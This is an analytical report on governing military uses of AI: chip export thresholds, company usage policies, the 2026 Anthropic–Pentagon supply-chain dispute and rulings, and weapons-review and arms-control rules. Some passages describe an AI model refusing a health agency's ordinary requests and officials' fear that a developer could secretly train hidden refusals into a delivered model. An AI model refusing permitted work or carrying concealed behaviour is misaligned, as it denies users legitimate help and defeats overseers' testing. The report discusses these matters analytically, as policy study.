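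The usual reply is that officials can count chips, but can't see what a foreign engineer intends or what is in a training set. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies make, and running large numbers of them takes a building and a great deal of electricity. Gupta and Reddie accept that this makes thresholds easy to administer, and they don't claim that computing power is irrelevant.

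The reply is fairly convincing for large language models. An intelligence service would need far more than 760 chips to train a rival to Claude, so a limit on chips would slow it down. The limit does little against a service that fine-tunes a published model, and nothing against a drone. Counting the chips each customer uses also becomes harder after they leave the factory. A shipping record gives the number of chips in a data centre, but only the operator knows who rented them last month, and the renter may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

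A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily help with drones. American rules already bar almost all exports of such electronics to Russia, but somebody evaded those rules, and investigators found Jetson boards in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. Requiring licences for every small board would mostly burden people such as the weed researchers. Better enforcement might do more, but the bureau's record is mixed. Its officials have asked Congress to raise their enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, while S&P Global reported in July that they had added no entity to their export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

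Gupta and Reddie propose defining a weaponised AI system by what someone intends to do with it or what it can already do. Independent testers would measure how well different combinations of data, software and chips perform dangerous tasks, such as recognising military targets through bad weather, and officials would use the results to set thresholds. This would be clearly better than choosing a round number and then negotiating over it.

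The hard part is deciding which civilian models to control. Gupta and Reddie would leave out a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can find military targets. But the *DroneFINE* results suggest that the retraining may not be very substantial. A tester would have to decide how many days of work and how many labelled pictures of tanks count as substantial.

Testing also depends on someone submitting the system. An American company that wants an export licence can be required to submit its system, but an army that downloads a published detection model and trains it on its own images doesn't need a licence, so the licensing process can't be used to require testing.

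## Who sets the limits on military use: company terms and government contracts

Export rules affect which foreigners can get an AI model, but they don't limit what the Pentagon does with one. Developers have tried to set such limits in their own terms. Google, OpenAI and Meta each banned military uses and later loosened the bans. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but kept two. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop those two, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. One court has found the government's actions illegal, and another has upheld the exclusion under a different law.

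### How companies loosened their bans

Google was one of the companies that worked on Project Maven's detection models. When its contract became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. He added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

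The phrase "principal purpose" could permit many military uses. Hardly any use of a general model has injury as its main purpose, and one could describe even a detector for drone video as an aid to analysts. The withdrawal didn't stop Maven either.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed "military and warfare" but kept a rule against using its service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted to allow national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA. By the end of that year, OpenAI was also working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

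Meta's terms for its Llama models banned uses in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama, and Meta said that project broke its rules. The ban seems to have restrained mainly those willing to obey it, such as American contractors.

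Google dropped its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer lists anything it will not build.

Most of these companies now have one set of rules for the public and another for governments. OpenAI's public policy, revised in October 2025, still bans developing or using weapons and requires the company's approval for national security work. The Pentagon uses ChatGPT under a separate contract. Anthropic also had a separate policy for the Pentagon, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. So outsiders can learn little from a company's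 published policy about what an army may do with its model.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides mostly did not contest the facts she set out.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

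The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

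Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers that might sabotage its systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel a company to supply something essential. He was threatening both to label Claude too dangerous to use and to force Anthropic to supply it because the government needed it. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

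Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, and the department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

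The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

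### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
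| Early order | Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The judges refused on 8 April to suspend it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: illegal | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Officials had earlier also argued that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, but by the time of the ruling they had moved away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

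Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael saying on 3 September, after Lin's ruling, that the designation still applied. One designation, made under the 2018 law, did still apply because Lin had no power over it.

In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and Katsas counted this as manipulation even if the company meant well. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote kill switch, but Katsas replied that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would keep needing new versions from a supplier it had stopped trusting.

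Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed in the same passage of the law. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Katsas's reading does seem very broad, because every AI developer trains its models and could therefore "manipulate" them.

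The two courts can both be right about their own statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but their accounts of the motive are incompatible. They drew opposite conclusions from the same two calm years. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's usage limits had caused no complaint since 2024, so the limits alone couldn't explain the punishment and the public criticism must have mattered. Katsas, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a $200 million contract, so the punishment must have been for its refusal rather than its speech.

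Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement. The breadth of the first orders fits Lin's explanation better, since a department that only wanted to avoid an unsuitable supplier had no need to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work. But Michael was still negotiating a contract after Amodei had criticised the department, which fits Katsas's explanation.

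Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to predict from.

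### Should the buyer or the supplier decide?

The government's best argument is that if the supplier interprets the limits, an executive whom nobody elected could overrule commanders during a war. Somebody has to decide what "mass surveillance" means, or whether a system that shoots down incoming drones counts as autonomous warfare. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this case in April. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes his post saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". As an example, Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

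Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. But even if Anthropic intended the phone call as a concession, it shows the difficulty with a limit that has exceptions. Someone has to grant the exceptions, and a commander under missile attack would not want to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows what its product can't do. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. This is an engineering claim, and the evidence on false alarms and misplaced trust gives it a good deal of support. A supplier that refuses to approve its product for work it can't do reliably is not taking command of military operations.

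This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did say that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its larger worry was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If an agency lawfully bought location records on millions of people and had Claude write a profile of each one, the danger would be that Claude did the job well. Anthropic's objection is to a gap in the law, and in a democracy the natural body to fill it is Congress. Anthropic could reasonably reply that Congress hasn't done so, and that in the meantime nobody is obliged to sell a tool for something they think is wrong.

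"Any lawful use" is less neutral than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to sue.

The two sides were closer than their public statements suggest on whether the government could use another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier. If either side may refuse the deal, the limits depend on who needs it more. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, which gave him the stronger bargaining position. A company whose model was far better than its rivals'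 would have more bargaining power, although the government might then be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act.

The supply-chain label changes that bargain because it makes refusal much more expensive than losing one customer. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. These are the company's own figures, and Lin's early order limited the damage, but other suppliers will still have noticed. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

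Congress may reduce that uncertainty. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill that would stop the department from designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a company's right to refuse but would not settle how the department may use the models it buys.

### What OpenAI, Google and SpaceX accepted

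OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the order against Anthropic. Google also agreed to provide models for classified networks, as did SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI and now supplies Grok. OpenAI has published parts of its contract. Outsiders know about Google's only from press reports of a document the company hasn't released, and even less is public about SpaceX's.

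| Company | Basic permission | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | The model may not direct them on its own where law or department policy requires human control |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance without proper human oversight | Not intended for them without proper human oversight |
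| SpaceX, as reported | All lawful uses | No further limit reported | No further limit reported |
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" | Banned mass surveillance of Americans | Banned |

OpenAI's terms resemble the ones Anthropic wanted but are narrower. Anthropic's ban would have covered even autonomous weapons that the law allows, while OpenAI's applies only where a law or policy already demands human control, so it adds little to the rules the department has to follow. The department also writes some of those rules. It last updated its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, which would help if the department later relaxed them.

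OpenAI added the surveillance wording in March, after critics said the first version allowed too much. The clause depends heavily on the word "intentional", so an analyst who searches foreign messages and also collects those of many Americans might not violate it.

Google reportedly accepted that it has no right to veto lawful operations and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The agreement's phrase "not intended for" reads more like a statement of purpose than a prohibition, and it isn't clear what Google could do if the department ignored it. A staff protest in 2018 led Google to end a much smaller contract, but the company went ahead with classified work in 2026 despite objections from hundreds of employees.

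OpenAI relies more on practical safeguards than on wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the department. A cloud-only model cannot steer drones that have lost their radio link, but it could still choose targets for drones that remain connected. Amodei criticized these safeguards harshly in a leaked memo to his staff, calling the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI, but he knew what the department had been asking for.

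### How a company can enforce a limit

A company can enforce a limit on use mainly by writing it into a contract, training the model to refuse, monitoring what users do, or placing its own security-cleared staff with the customer.

| Method | On the company's own servers | On a classified network | With downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company can cut off a customer who breaks it | The company may never hear of a breach | A foreign army can ignore the licence |
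| Refusals | The company can keep retraining the model | The customer can insist on a model that refuses less | Users can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | Software can scan requests and block some | The logs usually stay with the customer | None |
| Cleared staff | Seldom needed | They see only what the customer shows them | None |

A company may lose most of these methods when its model runs on a government network, as the example of Claude shows. The commercial version has software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the equivalent software gives each request a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company also can't read the department's requests, change a model after delivery or switch it off. The California court called the usage policy a "purely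 contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic's lack of access was awkward for both sides. It was the company's best defence against the charge that it might sabotage a military system, but it also meant that Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow the two limits for which the company had given up so much. If the department had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a contractor's leak, much as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

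Training a model to refuse certain requests is the only method of limiting its use that still works once the model is on a closed network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. The department feared that Anthropic could cause such refusals deliberately. Its lawyers told Lin's court that the company could secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version, but a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to detect.

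Refusals are also imprecise, because a model has only the request, not the purpose behind it. An agency could ask for a summary of one person's records, then make a million such requests in separate conversations, and each would look like part of an ordinary investigation. Similarly, a request to rank twelve vehicles by how closely they resemble a rocket launcher looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer or a missile.

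Staff with clearances can see more of the context. But Maven alone has so many users that a team of engineers could watch only a small fraction of the work. Secrecy rules would also stop them from describing a breach to the public, and perhaps to most of their own company. The department decides which projects they see and can withdraw their access.

These methods do little to limit military use once anyone can download a model's weights, as Meta found with ChatBIT. A developer that wants some control over military use therefore has a reason to keep its weights private, which conflicts with the case for letting researchers and small companies use them freely.

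### What the court papers leave hidden

The litigation has made public more about this relationship than the companies or the Pentagon would have chosen to publish, including emails, draft terms, Michael's memo and sworn statements about how Claude Gov works. These records are good evidence of what each side demanded and when. Some of the technical facts come from Anthropic's own staff, and the court accepted them because the government offered nothing to rebut them. Such testimony is weaker evidence than an independent inspection, though officials with access to the systems had strong reason to contradict a false statement.

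The papers contain much less about what the armed forces did with Claude. Neither court had to decide whether the department wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or wanted neither and objected on principle to a supplier ruling out those uses. The rulings also didn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

The government's later conduct makes its motives less clear. While its lawyers were defending the designation, other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was starting to use the model, according to news reports in the court record. An official could consistently believe that Claude is too valuable for rivals to have, as the June export order implied, and that Anthropic is too unreliable to depend on. But it is difficult to believe that the whole government thought Anthropic was likely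 to sabotage government systems.

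## Weapons reviews, AI laws and international talks

Governments could pass laws to settle the issues that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in a contract. But most existing rules on military technology cover weapons, and a language model that summarises intercepted messages usually doesn't count as a weapon.

A targeting cell might use a commercial model to reduce a day's intercepted calls to one page, which an officer reads before deciding whom or what to propose for attack. Whether the army has to review the software before using it depends on how its lawyers define a means of warfare. European AI law exempts the army's use. The main political declarations on military AI cover it but are voluntary, and the arms talks in Geneva concern weapons that select and attack targets without an officer's decision.

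The cell still has to obey the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflicts, explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that this law applies to all means and methods of warfare, with or without AI. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. UN investigators thought the United States had failed to do this at Minab. This duty applies to each attack, but it is much less clear whether anyone has to check the software beforehand.

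### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this requirement is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. The duty begins when a state first studies a new weapon and continues through development and purchase. Each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to show the result to anyone.

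More than 170 states have joined the protocol, though few have shown that they review weapons systematically. The United States and Israel have not ratified it. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, the United States reviews its weapons anyway, while Israel does not.

The intercept summariser isn't a weapon, so whether it needs a review depends on whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. On a narrow reading, a means of warfare must do damage, so the summariser is exempt. ICRC (2022) describes a wider reading, based on what an item adds to a force's offensive capability. It covers unarmed equipment such as mine-clearing vehicles, and many states now review cyber tools as well. If a mine-clearing vehicle qualifies, software that shapes an officer's choice of targets should too.

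The wider reading would also include weather forecasts and payroll software, since they help an army fight, and no legal office could review everything. A workable limit might be to review only software whose output is used to decide whom or what to attack. This would cover the summariser but not GenAI.mil's job descriptions.

A review would probably approve the summariser, since an army can lawfully summarise phone calls. The review would be useful mainly for the conditions it set. Lawyers who knew that Israeli software had confused a grenade launcher with a payment might insist that an Arabic speaker listen to the recording before anyone proposes a target. They would also have to decide how long their approval lasts, because developers replace commercial models every few months and a new version may make different mistakes.

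### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued the American policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

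The strictest part, the senior review, applies to plans to develop or field an autonomous weapon. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

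The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator must choose an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank and letting the weapon search for one is not enough. A Ukrainian drone that locks on to a lorry its pilot has marked would be semi-autonomous, while the Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target at a petrol station would be autonomous.

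The intercept summariser could be exempt from senior review in two ways. The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that writes summaries appears to be one. If officials instead treated it as part of a weapon, it would still be semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review either. The definition of semi-autonomous allows software to cue potential targets and prioritise selected ones as long as a person does the selecting.

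The distinction between semi-autonomous weapons and other software still matters. Semi-autonomous weapons must go through a legal review and realistic testing, including tests against an enemy trying to defeat them, but this directive requires neither for software that isn't part of a weapon system.

Even for real weapons, it is hard to tell how strict the senior review is. The 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to advise officials, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive.

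### A revision that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The same memorandum scrapped a rule that did apply to the intercept summariser. A framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers that it was. Trump's memorandum cancelled Biden's and its associated guidance, and ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The warning was a modest safeguard, but with it an officer reading the summaries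 would at least have known that nobody had checked them.

A week after Trump signed, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He assumed that the directive should cover decision-support software, which the 2023 version mostly leaves out.

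In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a different change. They argue that officials still think of the drone as the autonomous weapon, although the software commanding a hundred drones may be what selects the targets. They would count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human action. This seems right, and the existing definition arguably allows it. But it wouldn't cover the summariser, because an officer still selects the targets.

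Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. Congress might also put some of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but it doesn't define human judgement.

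### The military exclusion in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU. National authorities enforce most of it, and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Article 2 excludes systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, including private contractors working for an army.

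The exclusion depends on the purpose of each use, so the Act can start or stop applying to a system even if its code stays the same.

| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army uses a civilian language model, modified or not | Not to the army's use. The developer keeps its duties in the civilian market |
| Police borrow a system built for an army, even temporarily | Yes, to the police use. The police have to make sure it complies |
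| A company sells one system to armies and police forces | Yes, to the company. The army's own use is still exempt |

The Act therefore does not cover the targeting cell's use of the summariser. If the cell passed the software to detectives to summarise suspected smugglers' calls, the Act would cover that use.

Since August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties still apply when an army is a customer, but they concern the model in general and don't give EU regulators the right to ask how often it misreads an intercepted call. It is less clear whether the duties cover a version made only for an army, because the military exclusion mentions AI systems and not models.

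One reason the Act's preamble gives for the military exclusion is that international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is reasonable for autonomous weapons, which diplomats have at least been discussing. It is less convincing for the summariser, because the international rules that might cover it are either disputed, like Article 36, or voluntary.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds governments, but each government largely decides how to carry it out. It does not cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to national security activities, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights. An army's targeting cell would be completely exempt, while a civilian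 spy agency running the same model would still have to meet this looser obligation.

### Voluntary commitments

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so it clearly applies to the summariser. Governments that endorse it commit to senior oversight of high-consequence uses, to testing, and to training staff to resist automation bias. The training commitment fits an officer reading a page of summaries better than anything in Directive 3000.09. But each government judges its own compliance, and there is no penalty for ignoring the declaration.

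The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which has also produced voluntary statements about military AI in general. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and, since 2024, on military AI more broadly. These resolutions are not binding either, and mostly call for consultations and reports.

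| Commitment or vote | Support | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but didn't sign; the hosts didn't invite Russia |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against | Russia and India voted against |
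| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | China |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against | Russia voted against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against | The United States, Russia and Israel voted against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

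The large majorities at the UN are good evidence of what most governments want, or at least will vote for, but not of restraint by the armies that use the most AI. The American position also changed under a new president. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration but voted against a UN resolution two years later, and then declined to sign the statement at A Coruña.

### The arms talks in Geneva

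Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, countries at a week-long conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

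Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin this year. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) carries a Reuters report that around 100 countries backed binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final text left open whether any rules will be binding.

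ABC News reported that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Russia seems to have done more to weaken the outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. It could do so because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can also reject whatever the experts produce in 2028.

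Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Others did this for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions a decade later, after talks by consensus had disappointed them. Both efforts produced bans, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them. The same three countries would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way.

Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons may not cover the intercept summariser. There is no agreed international definition of these weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the ICRC (2026) and many states use one that depends on whether a human intervenes after activation. The user of an autonomous weapon can't know in advance exactly who or what it will hit. The ICRC separately states that a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision.

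### When the software no longer waits for an officer

Suppose the army now connects the model to armed drones. The model reads the intercepts, picks a location and sends a drone to destroy whatever it finds there, without anyone approving the attack. Quite different rules would then apply to the same weights.

| Instrument | Model summarises calls for an officer | Model sends drones without approval |
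|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Depends on the state's reading of "means or method" | Review required, as part of a weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | Senior review, unless officials waive it |
| EU AI Act | Army's use exempt | Army's use exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Outside | Outside |
| US-led declaration and REAIM | Inside, but voluntary | Inside, but voluntary |
| Geneva talks | Probably outside | Inside, if countries agree on rules |

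The difference between the two columns is whether a person gives approval. Real cases fall between the two, as with the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Legally he made a decision, so the software counts as decision support. An army that wants to avoid the strictest reviews therefore has a reason to keep a person approving names, but much less reason to give that person time to consider each one.

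This is probably the biggest weakness in the present rules. They could address it by setting conditions for the approval, such as giving the approver access to the original recording and the authority to refuse. The political declaration comes closest to addressing it, by calling for training against automation bias.

### Can anyone check how an army uses a model?

The argument for regulating AI by use is that a law firm and a military targeting cell can run the same model, so a single rule for both would either burden the firm needlessly or fail to constrain the cell. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, wants rules on targeting itself. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* proposes that AI should not be the primary basis for decisions about life and death, and that states should disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what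 harm results.

The objection is that outsiders can't see how a government uses AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for roughly this reason. Even Anthropic couldn't read what the Pentagon asked Claude. A government could promise to keep language models out of targeting, secretly break the promise and gain an advantage over rivals who kept theirs.

Regulating a technology by its use has worked before, but only when there was something to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, since industry needs many of the same substances. Inspectors visit factories and check whether the types and quantities of chemicals make sense for peaceful work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after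 joining it.

Autonomous drones sometimes leave evidence of their use, such as the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia. This evidence could support a treaty, but only after an attack. Software that summarises intercepted calls leaves no such evidence, because a missile strike looks the same whether the officer read a summary or listened to every call.

The objection is therefore strong against a treaty between rivals that would limit decision-support software, but weaker against rules that a country applies to its own forces. A parliamentary committee or a military inspector with the right clearance can ask for records that no government would hand over to a rival. If a rule required analysts to play the original recording before proposing a person as a target, the system could log each playback, and an inspector could compare the log with the list of targets. Faking those records would take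 much more effort than filling in a form saying that a human had reviewed the summary.
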